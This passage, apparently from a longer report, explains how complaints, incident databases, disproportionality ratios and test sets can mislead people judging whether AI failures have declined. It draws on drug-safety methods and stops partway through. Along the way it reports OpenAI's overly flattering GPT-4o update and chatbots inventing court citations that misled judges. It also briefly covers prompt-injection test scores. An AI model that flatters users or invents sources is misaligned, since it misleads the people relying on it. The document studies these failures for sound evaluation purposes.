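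Their monthly counts allow a closer look. The last column is the number of side effects divided by the number of patients.

| Month | Patients | Side effects | Per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Nov – 13 Dec 2012 | 1,251 | 158 | 12.6 |
| *Warfarin caution* | | | |
| 14 Dec – 13 Jan | 1,453 | 188 | 12.9 |
| 14 Jan – 13 Feb | 1,757 | 153 | 8.7 |
| 14 Feb – 13 Mar | 1,938 | 172 | 8.9 |
| 17 Apr – 16 May | 2,026 | 142 | 7.0 |
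| *Warfarin ban, liver caution* | | | |
| 17 May – 16 Jun | 1,914 | 99 | 5.2 |
| 5 Jul – 4 Aug | 1,733 | 71 | 4.1 |
| *Gut caution* | | | |
| 5 Aug – 4 Sep | 1,662 | 64 | 3.9 |
| 5 Oct – 4 Nov | 1,429 | 51 | 3.6 |

Doctors did record fewer side effects per patient. But the rate also fell by about a fifth between March and May 2013, when there was no new warning, probably because side effects of iguratimod are most common around the eighth week of treatment and become rarer afterwards. Enrolment ended in April, so the average patient was further into treatment each month after that, and the rate would have fallen even without warnings. Patients who reacted badly could also stop taking the drug, leaving those who tolerated it.

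The warfarin caution is very unlikely to have caused much of the first drop. Side effects fell 27% from 158, or by about 43, in a month, but only 40 patients in the whole study took both drugs, and only 26 of those had any side effect.

The liver result is more promising because the warning was about a specific reaction. In the month after it, liver reactions fell from 27 to 13, while all other side effects fell from 115 to 86. If liver reactions had fallen only as fast as the rest, there would have been about 20. The evidence that the warning worked is therefore a difference of about seven patients, which chance could easily produce. Shibata and colleagues, all employees of Eisai, which sold the drug, had no comparison group. They could have used the same data to compare patients at the same week of treatment before and after each warning, which would have removed the most obvious alternative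 explanation.

Even when every patient was followed, the count still depended on doctors' judgement about which events to record as side effects of the drug. Shibata and colleagues suggest that doctors looked harder for side effects just after launch.

### What a fall in reports can support

A fall in reports is weaker evidence of lower risk when changes in the other terms could explain it. Suppose reports about a drug fall by 60% while sales stay level. If the risk has not changed, the share of side effects that get reported must have dropped to 40% of its old level, say from 10% to 4%. That share varied by much more than this across Hazell and Shakir's studies, so such a fall alone is weak evidence of lower risk. For a 95% fall, the share would have to drop from 10% to 0.5%, which is harder to believe unless the rules or the collection effort changed.

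When reports of mild side effects fall but reports of serious ones hold steady, waning interest is a more likely explanation than lower risk. A fall in reports of only one side effect is better evidence of lower risk, because waning interest should reduce all reports about the drug. Ratios computed from reports rely on this reasoning. Neither pattern is conclusive. To confirm a decline, researchers need a defined group of patients, the same method of finding side effects throughout, and a comparison that accounts for who the patients are and how long they have been on the drug.

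The reports are still worth reading when their total falls. Side effects of iguratimod per patient fell by almost half between December 2012 and May 2013. That May, the death of a patient who was also taking warfarin led to a ban on combining the two drugs. Of the 40 people who took both, 19 had bleeding or abnormal clotting results, but the group was too small to affect the overall rate much.

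## What complaints and incident counts show about AI systems

Complaints about AI have the same gaps as reports about drugs, but they are still one of the best ways to learn that something has gone wrong. In three well-documented cases since April 2025, users complained about a fault that the company's tests had not revealed.

### Faults that users found first

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company began rolling out a more flattering version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown the company that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

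*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why OpenAI released the update. The company's test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. The update also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. OpenAI thinks this probably made the flattery worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

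The ratings and the public complaints therefore pointed in opposite directions. A person who clicks thumbs-up is usually judging a single answer, and a flattering answer is pleasant to read. Many people who complained online had seen other users' examples, and some had tried to provoke bad answers. A company that tracked only thumbs-down clicks could have recorded an improvement during the week when the problem was worst.

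The second case began in August 2025, when users of Anthropic's Claude said that its answers had got worse. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, traced the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the models. One bug sent some requests for Sonnet 4, a Claude model, to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to the way Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word.

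Users who complained about Claude were right that something had broken, and Anthropic thanked them in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. But the complaints gave little idea of the problem's size or cause. Anthropic called them a "confusing mix of reports", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). One of the three bugs sent at least one message to the wrong server for about 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool. On Google's cloud service, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, and the other two bugs did not occur there. Any Google customer who complained about Claude that month was almost certainly describing something else, perhaps an ordinary bad answer.

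For three weeks, a bug at Anthropic misdirected 0.8% of requests, and complaints looked like normal variation. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when the share of misdirected requests began to climb towards 16%. Even then, Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect the jump with a change to the servers. A company that cut a failure from 0.8% of requests to zero might likewise see no change in its complaints.

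Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a similar case from the next spring. Some users had found that Claude Code thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze, so Anthropic reduced the default reasoning effort on 4 March. Users then complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A bug introduced on 26 March kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to write shorter messages, which made Claude worse at programming.

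Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. Some employees were using a different version from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed the reasoning bug in most sessions. When the company later ran a broader set of tests on the April instruction, one showed a 3% drop. It credits the repairs to users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

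According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the underlying models had not changed. People who said the model had got worse were therefore right that the product had declined but wrong to blame the model. The 4 March change also shows that complaints about one fault can fall because a company has replaced it with another.

### Why silence is weak evidence of repair

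In all three cases, complaints rose because something had broken. A fall in complaints is much weaker evidence that a company has repaired a fault. People may lose interest in a familiar failure or find it too dull to post about, and researchers have measured something close to both effects. People may also leave the product, though the evidence for this is only anecdotal. That they avoid the requests that go wrong, or stop noticing the errors, is conjecture.

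*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on fading interest. It covers 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. The share of posts about particular uses, such as programming, fell even though ChatGPT kept gaining users. The researchers suggest that people no longer found these uses surprising enough to post about, or had moved to more specialised forums.

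Complaints did not obviously fade in the same way. Among posts asking for help, the share saying ChatGPT was not working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025, while requests for basic guidance fell from 61% to 26%. The study supports the general idea that people stop posting about what they are used to. Users may well tire of reporting invented facts, as British doctors tired of reporting mild side effects, but these figures don't show whether they do.

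The same study also shows that a small group of users can produce a large share of the complaints. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The study found 1,332 posts from the following week that expressed anger at a version of the product, objected to the removal or complained of missing conversations. At least 406 (30.5%) involved emotional support or attachment to the chatbot. Such conversations make up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages, according to a usage study that Dai and colleagues cite. People who were attached to GPT-4o had more to lose from its removal, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5 failed them more often.

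That week is also a bad starting point for any comparison because the forum had 4,898 posts, while the average over the three years was 125 a day, or about 875 a week.

Complaints can fall because the users who made them have left. During the trouble with Claude Code, Fortune (2026) reported that several people said they had cancelled their subscriptions. These cancellations show that users do leave, but not how many. The effect could be large if the people who leave are the ones who complain most. Suppose that a tenth of users do difficult work and make half of all complaints. If half of those users leave, complaints will fall by a quarter with no change in the product.

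Users might also learn which requests fail and stop making them. Someone who has twice caught a chatbot inventing page numbers will probably look up the next one elsewhere. This would reduce actual failures as well as complaints, so even a perfect measurement of live traffic would show a decline, although the model would still fail just as often on the same requests. Errors could also become more plausible. A real court case with a wrongly described ruling is harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. If a new model invented fewer cases but misdescribed more real ones, users could report fewer errors while receiving just as many.

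### Invented citations in court

In court filings, by contrast, the incident count has risen steeply but the failure rate may have fallen. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In his post *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake.

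Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The table's May 2026 total comes from the database itself, the October total from Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, and the other earlier totals from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025).

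| Date | Cases listed | Cases added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total grew almost fifteenfold in 16 months. But a running total rises even when the problem is stable, and Charlotin added cases no faster after May than in the five months before. The rate of new cases was rising when eDiscovery Today wrote its headline, but it may have levelled off since. The dates he added cases are only a rough guide to that rate, because some decisions probably reach him months late.

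To see how entries relate to the failure rate, it helps to take one group. Vaquill counted the American entries that involved a lawyer and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 10 October. For each year:

entries = filings prepared with AI × share containing invented material × chance that such a filing ends up in the database

A filing enters Charlotin's database only if a judge or an opponent notices the invented material, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. Entries rose by a factor of 26 between 2024 and 2026. If lawyers prepared ten times as many filings with AI in 2026 as in 2024, and a filing with invented material was four times as likely to end up in the database, an unchanged failure rate would have multiplied entries by 40. The actual factor of 26 would then mean that the share of AI-prepared filings with invented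 material fell by about a third.

If the number of filings had grown only fivefold and the chance of an entry had only doubled, the same 361 entries would mean the failure rate had risen to 2.6 times its old level. All these growth figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones, so the count is compatible with either a large improvement or a large deterioration.

Courts and opposing parties may have become better at catching invented citations. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases now mark citations to invented authority. eDiscovery Today considered whether people were simply getting better at identifying cases, and asked why, if so, nobody had found many more from 2023 and 2024. This is a good reply to the suggestion that Charlotin now searches harder, because he can still find old decisions.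 It doesn't answer the suggestion that courts notice more, because if nobody challenged a fake citation in 2023, no court wrote about it and there is no decision to find.

The count may also miss subtler errors. Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated, usually a court case that did not exist. Six involved only false quotations or misrepresented sources, and two did not specify the error. A quick search can show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real ruling to notice that a filing misdescribes it. If chatbots switched from inventing cases to misdescribing real ones, the number of entries could fall even if just as many filings misled the court.

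Even a complete count would reveal little about any particular AI system. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", so the entries cannot show whether one version of ChatGPT invents fewer cases than the last. A study that puts known questions to a known product can be more informative. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Repeating the study on later versions would show whether those products had improved on those questions.

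### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor have a much wider scope. The first accepts submissions from the public, and the second collects AI-related news headlines from around the world. Dai and colleagues point out that such collections typically consist of news events connected in some way to any deployed AI system, often through misuse.

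Many of these events are not failures of a model. One entry concerns police in New Orleans who used banned facial-recognition software, which would be objectionable even if the software never made a mistake. Another, in the AI Incident Database, groups dozens of news reports about an allegation that OpenAI did not alert the police to violent ChatGPT conversations before a school shooting in Canada. Each entry counts as one incident. The counts leave out model failures such as an invented citation that a student notices and deletes.

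The databases do not record how much AI systems are used, and they combine many different systems, so a rise in incidents does not necessarily mean that AI is failing more often. A fall could mean that editors have lost interest in a familiar kind of story. Abraham and colleagues found that even for self-driving cars, incidents collected from the news barely tracked the official collision reports. The databases are more useful as a catalogue of possible failures, from which researchers can choose one to measure properly.

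### Aggregated individual reporting

Scattered posts can be informative if someone analyses them systematically. Dai and colleagues used a program to find 128 recurring topics in the Reddit posts and a language model to label each post by topic. They then fitted a line to each topic's share of posts over time, letting it bend only at the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. The shares of posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support and about feeling attached to it both began to rise when GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

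Their monitoring method compares new posts on a topic with the topic's past level and limits the chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring continues. When they ran it on the old posts in chronological order, it detected the rise in emotional use by October 2024, six months before the flattering update. To get that warning at the time, though, someone would have had to choose to monitor those topics before knowing they would matter.

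The rise was also in posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support, many of which were favourable. About a fifth of them described ChatGPT having a positive impact, compared with under 2% of all posts. The researchers add that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and that they cannot claim GPT-4o caused the change, partly because OpenAI released other features around the same time. Without usage data, readers also can't tell from the posts how many people were relying on ChatGPT in this way.

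In their other paper, Dai and colleagues propose a purpose-built alternative called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences with it, and an administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system is behaving, then acts on certain results. For ChatGPT, a report might contain a transcript and a comment, and a pattern of dangerous flattery might lead OpenAI to restore an earlier model. The closest existing example is VAERS, the American system for reports of harm after vaccination. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines in individual patients, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped to show that the risk was mainly to younger men. Dai and colleagues knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

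This would remove some of the problems with social media. Every report would concern a known system, and dull failures would be more likely to attract attention. A transcript would let investigators confirm that the failure had happened and try the same request on a later version. But the reports would still come only from people who had noticed a failure and bothered to report it. Dai and colleagues also expect that some people would submit misleading reports, perhaps in organised campaigns, and that others would never hear of the system. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a government-linked reporting system for AI and warns that broad or vague reporting requirements could overwhelm it with poor data. Tightening those requirements later would reduce the number of reports even if the AI had not changed.

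Who runs the reporting system also matters. A company could divide the number of reports by the number of conversations and check whether a jump coincided with a change to its product, but it could also withhold unwelcome results. An independent organisation would have more reason to publish them, but it would usually know little beyond what the reports contained, so it could not tell a fall in failures from a fall in use. It might also run out of money, since many outside audits depend on foundation grants.

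## Comparing shares of reports instead of counts

People outside an AI company can count complaints about a chatbot, but they rarely know how many conversations produced them. Drug safety researchers have the same problem, and they often use disproportionality analysis, in which they check whether bleeding, say, makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Because this method compares shares, growth in the use of a product does not by itself change the result, but many other things do.

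### The two-by-two table

Suppose a database holds 6,000 reports from one year, each about a single chatbot failure. Of the 1,000 reports about model A, 60 concern invented facts, as do 100 of the 5,000 reports about other models.

| | Invented facts | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 60 | b = 940 | 1,000 |
| Other models | c = 100 | d = 4,900 | 5,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

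PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 6% ÷ 2% = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, the number of reports about invented facts for each report about something else:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (60 ÷ 940) ÷ (100 ÷ 4,900) = 3.13

The two ratios are close whenever the failure accounts for a small share of reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ROR is:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

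For model A, the interval runs from 2.25 to 4.34. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rules for deciding that a combination deserves attention. One requires at least three reports and an interval whose lower end exceeds 1. Another requires at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from chance) of at least 4. Model A's invented facts meet both.

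The identity from the first section shows what the ratio measures. Leaving aside mistaken complaints, the number of reports of a failure is exposures × failure rate × chance that someone notices and reports it. Exposures are the same for all of model A's failures, so dividing a by b cancels them. The same happens in the other row, which leaves:

ROR = (relative failure rate for model A ÷ relative failure rate for other models) × (relative chance of a report for model A ÷ relative chance of a report for other models)

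"Relative" here means invented facts compared with all other failures. The second bracket equals 1 if people report every failure of model A more readily by the same factor, perhaps because the model is new. It also equals 1 if a news story makes people more likely to report invented facts by any chatbot. The ratio is wrong when people become more or less likely to report particular failures of particular models.

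Even when the second bracket equals 1, the ROR does not give model A's failure rate. If the company halved every kind of failure, model A would have 30 reports about invented facts out of 500, and neither ratio would change.

### Small counts

A database with hundreds of products and thousands of kinds of event contains many product-event combinations with only one or two reports. If we expect 0.05 reports of a combination and receive one, the observed number is 20 times the expected number, but a ratio based on a single report is very weak evidence. Bayesian methods move such ratios closer to 1, and move them further when there are fewer reports.

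The information component does this on a logarithmic scale. The expected number is what model A would have if its reports had the same mix as the whole database, or 1,000 × 160 ÷ 6,000 = 26.7. In a common version, analysts add half a report to both numbers:

information component = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

A score of zero means that the number of reports matches expectation, and each additional unit means twice as many reports relative to expectation. Model A's score is 1.16, almost the same as the 1.17 it would have without the adjustment. But for one report against 0.05 expected, the adjustment lowers the ratio inside the brackets from 20 to 2.7. For 100 reports against 5 expected, it lowers the same ratio only to 18.3.

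To calculate the empirical Bayes geometric mean, analysts estimate the amount of shrinkage from the database. They first measure how widely the ratios of observed to expected reports vary across all combinations, then use that spread to pull each ratio toward the typical value. The pull is strong for combinations with few reports and slight for those with many. Analysts often flag a combination when the lower end of its 90% interval is at least 2. Both methods reduce false alarms from small numbers, but neither corrects for a change in what people choose to report.

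### How the ratio can fall without an improvement

Suppose next year's reports are identical except that a scandal brings 1,000 extra reports about model A's flattery. The model still gets 60 reports of invented facts, but now out of 2,000 reports instead of 1,000. The PRR halves to 1.5, below the usual threshold of 2. The ROR falls to 1.52, and its interval, from 1.10 to 2.10, does not overlap last year's. The interval allows only for chance, so an analyst could call the fall statistically significant and still be wrong to conclude that the model invents facts less often.

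The table shows this case and three others, all with invented figures. In none of them does model A's failure rate change.

| What differs | Model A's reports about invented facts | Comparison group's reports about invented facts | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 60 of 1,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 3.0 |
| Scandal over model A's flattery | 60 of 2,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 1.5 |
| Scandal over a rival's invented facts | 60 of 1,000 | 500 of 5,400 | 0.6 |
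| 40 copies of one complaint counted once | 21 of 961 | 100 of 5,000 | 1.1 |
| Comparison with legal research tools only | 60 of 1,000 | 50 of 900 | 1.1 |

The two scandals are examples of masking, in which a flood of reports about one thing hides another. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the reports that may be responsible. For the flattery scandal, that means removing every report about flattery for all models. If flattery originally accounted for a tenth of the reports in each row, the PRR without it is (60 ÷ 900) ÷ (100 ÷ 4,500), or 3.0, both before and after the scandal. For the rival's scandal, it means removing all reports about that rival. The analyst has to work out which reports to remove, which is easy after a famous scandal and harder when several smaller stories overlap.

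Duplicate reports can raise or lower the ratio. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* removed 3.4 million of the 21.6 million records downloaded from the FDA's database, about 16%, as duplicates. It kept one record for each case number, which would not catch a single reaction that a doctor and a manufacturer had reported under different numbers. Duplicates could be harder to remove from complaints about AI, since a funny screenshot may circulate for weeks without a case number. The AI Incident Database holds more than 3,000 reports, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), and its editors group reports of the same incident by hand. If they grouped duplicates more thoroughly, the ratio for a widely shared failure would drop.

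In the last row of the table, model A is a legal research tool. Invented facts make up three times as large a share of its reports as of other models' reports, but about the same share as for other legal tools, so most of the excess may come from the task. But a narrower comparison can also hide a real problem. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that harms the heart. The harm stands out in a comparison with all drugs but may disappear in a comparison with other cancer drugs, many of which are also known to harm the heart. They advise starting with the whole database and using narrower groups as a check. A claim about change over time also needs a fixed comparison group, because changing which models are in the group could change the ratio.

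### A method for finding suspects

*The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) traces the approach to a 1992 study by Bruno Stricker of the antibiotic cefaclor and serum sickness, an allergic reaction. Since then, researchers have used it mainly to pick out drug-reaction combinations that deserve a closer look. A biased ratio does limited damage there, because someone then reads the individual reports and, if the drug still looks suspect, other researchers study groups of patients of known size. Anyone who uses the ratio as proof of a decline skips those later steps.

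Even for drugs, over 75% of published disproportionality analyses omitted information that readers would need to understand and repeat them, and over 66% overstated their findings, according to Fusaroli and colleagues. The number published rose from 40 in 2017 to 180 in 2021. To improve reporting, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a 14-item checklist called READUS-PV. In *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) explain the checklist. They ask researchers to say clearly that the method alone "cannot prove causation or measure incidence", justify the comparison group, explain how they removed duplicates and publish the four numbers in the table.

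In an item that bears directly on claims of decline, Fusaroli and colleagues discourage researchers from treating the absence of a signal as the absence of risk, or unusually few reports as evidence that a drug protects people. Likewise, a PRR of 0.6 for model A would not justify saying that the model rarely invents facts.

The evidence that the ratio follows the real risk is limited. Several studies have compared disproportionality results with relative risks from trials and patient records, and found correlations only for certain predictable side effects. Cutroneo and colleagues describe these correlations as moderate to weak. They also advise against ranking drugs by these ratios, because a fair ranking would require people to report problems with each drug equally readily. Two successive versions of one chatbot may come closer to that condition than two different drugs, since many of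 the same people use both versions. But the newer version may attract more attention, and some of its users may report old faults less often after months of seeing them.

### What shares can add to a claim of decline

An analyst can put two versions of the same model in the rows of the table. Suppose that, in their first three months, the old version of model A drew 1,000 reports, 60 of them about invented facts, and the new version drew 800, 20 of them about invented facts. If every kind of report had fallen by the same proportion, we would expect 48 reports about invented facts from the new version, not 20. The ROR for the new version against the old is 0.40, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.67, so reports about invented facts fell more than other reports did, and the difference is too large to put down to chance.

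That rules out waning interest in the product as a whole. Waning interest in invented facts could still explain the fall, which we can partly check by comparing model A with other models. Suppose the share of their reports about invented facts also fell over the same period, from 2% to 1%. Model A's PRR against them was 6% ÷ 2% = 3.0 and is now 2.5% ÷ 1% = 2.5. Its share fell by 58%, but its PRR fell by only 17%, so most of the drop was common to all the chatbots. People may have stopped bothering to report invented facts, or all the companies may have reduced them. We can't tell which from the reports, but either way model A's maker has little basis for claiming special success.

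Computing the ratio month by month helps distinguish a repair from a temporary surge in reports. In the flattery example, the ratio would drop in the month of the scandal and recover as the extra reports stopped. A repair should produce a lasting drop that starts when the company releases it. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for suspected stimulated reporting.

Analysts can also narrow the table to one task or group of users. If a company says it has fixed invented citations in legal research, the share of complaints about citations should fall much more among lawyers than among programmers. If it falls equally in both groups, something other than the repair is probably responsible. However, narrowing the table makes the estimate less precise. With 6 reports out of 100 in one period and 2 out of 80 in the next, the shares are the same as in the example above, but the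 interval for the ROR runs from 0.08 to 2.05, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

### A sequential test for groups that report more than their share

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a system harms one group of people more than others. The test compares the group's share of reports with its share of users, so it does not require reports about other products. The tester must know who the users are, so testing a chatbot usually requires the company's help.

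The test raises an alarm if a group's share of reports exceeds β times its share of users, where the analyst chooses β. A group can exceed that limit because it suffers more harm or because it reports harm more readily. To separate the two, the researchers assume a ceiling, b, on how many reports the group sends per harmful event, compared with the average for all users. Then:

group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β ÷ b

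Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users and the test shows that they send at least 17.5% of reports, so β is 1.75. We can't determine b from the reports alone, but if teenagers send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average user, their rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. If they might send twice as many, we can conclude only that their rate is at least 0.875 times the average, so they may suffer no extra harm.

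Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who runs an ordinary significance test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues avoid this with a method based on betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that a group's share of reports is above the limit. If the limit is 20%, one possible bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 when a report comes from the group and by 0.9 when it does not. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If it sends 40%, the money typically reaches $290 after about 80 reports.

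A gambler with no edge has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290, however long the betting goes on. An analyst who watches 29 groups and raises an alarm when the bet on any of them reaches $290 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The actual method also adjusts the size of the bet after each report. It assumes that reports are independent draws from an unchanging mix. An organised campaign would violate this assumption, but the researchers explain how to relax it.

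The researchers tried the test on reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order in which VAERS received them. With β set to 2 and people divided into 29 groups by age and sex, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Both alarms were right, but the researchers already knew to look at heart inflammation. They also had only separate figures for age and sex, so they had to estimate how many vaccinated people were in each group.

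Their other trial used real decisions on American mortgage applications but simulated complaints. Applicants counted as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. When every rejected applicant complained and β was 1.2, the betting method needed 519 complaints on average to flag a group, and the groups it flagged first had suffered the harm at 1.65 times the average rate. With β at 1.8, it needed almost 10,000. The researchers also simulated applicants with weaker finances complaining more often. In one such run, with β at 1.6, a faster version of the test flagged groups that had sent more than their share of complaints but whose rate of harm was on average only 1.05 times the overall rate.

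The test looks for an excess, so finding none may only mean that too few reports have arrived. It also cannot detect a repair that helps everyone equally, because each group's share of reports would stay the same. It would be most useful for checking a narrower claim, such as that a company has fixed a fault that mainly affected people writing in Hindi. If the claim is true, their share of reports about the fault should fall towards their share of users.

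### Applying this to AI incidents

No one seems to have published a disproportionality analysis of an AI incident database. The nearest thing is a list in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) of the companies whose systems appear most often in the AI Incident Database, with Tesla at 39 incidents (6%) and OpenAI at 20 (3%). The list gives no expected numbers to compare these with. A disproportionality analysis would require counting how many of OpenAI's 20 incidents concerned, say, invented facts, and how many of all other companies' incidents did.

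The database has no consistent labels for working that out. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, report that the database hosts several classification schemes but that nobody has applied any of them to every incident. They also note that people in the field have not agreed whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many.

*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) warns that incident data cannot give the probability of an incident. Drug reports have the same limitation, so this would not prevent anyone from calculating an ROR. The small numbers are a bigger obstacle. If 3 of OpenAI's 20 incidents concerned invented facts, compared with 30 of 600 for other companies, the ROR would be 3.4, with an interval from 0.9 to 12. Because that interval includes 1, the apparent excess could be due to chance,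 and so could a later fall in the ROR to 1.

The Reddit posts about ChatGPT described in the previous section are a more promising source because they are numerous and already labelled by topic. They don't allow a comparison with other chatbots, but a researcher could check whether complaints about invented facts became rarer relative to other complaints after a new model came out, much as in the example with two versions of model A.

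## Judging improvements on test sets

Unlike complaints, a test gives a failure rate, but only for its own prompts. The failure rate in live traffic is an average over all kinds of requests, weighted by how common each kind is, and a test nearly always weights them differently.

Suppose hard questions make up 10% of a chatbot's real use, but its maker fills 80% of a test with them to see more errors. A new model halves the error rate on hard questions and does worse on easy ones.

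| | Old model | New model | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 40% | 20% | −50% |
| Easy questions | 2% | 4.5% | +125% |
| Test (80% hard) | 32.4% | 16.9% | −48% |
| Real use (10% hard) | 5.8% | 6.05% | +4% |

If the new model had been at least as good on both kinds of question, errors would have fallen in real use too, though not necessarily by 48%. So a lower error rate on a test implies a lower one in use only if the model has not got worse at something that is common in use but underrepresented in the test. Separate results for each kind of request can show whether this has happened, which a single overall percentage can't.

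Test results sometimes differ from what happens in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that, in simulated conversations with vulnerable users, the new model scored slightly worse than its predecessor at not encouraging emotional reliance, though the difference could have been due to chance. A trial with real users showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity.

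### A test that contained only primes

In the summer of 2023 many users thought GPT-4 had got worse. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou seemed to confirm this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of the model. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with an equal number of primes and non-primes. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, so the decline on this task was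 real but much smaller than the study first reported.

The same flaw can produce a false improvement. If a test of flattery contains only users who are wrong, a model that contradicts everybody will get a perfect score, so the test also needs users who are right. OpenAI similarly measures both how often a model handles harmful requests safely and how often it refuses harmless ones.

### Tests that have become too easy

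A test is saturated when it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. One of OpenAI's tests measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), scores on this test rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 1.000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Sol scored 0.910 on a second set with stronger attacks. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries at each scenario succeeded against Sol an estimated 27.0% of the time. OpenAI has since dropped both of its older tests.

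A test can also stop being useful well below a perfect score, if most of the remaining variation comes from the grading. OpenAI thinks HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, is approaching this "noise ceiling". GPT-5 scored 57.7 and GPT-6 Astra, released 13 months later, scored 58.3. On HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, the score rose from 46.2 to 64.7 over the same period. A flat HealthBench score is therefore poor evidence that nothing improved.

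Developers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one, and prompts that current models get wrong are an obvious source.

### Tests built from earlier failures

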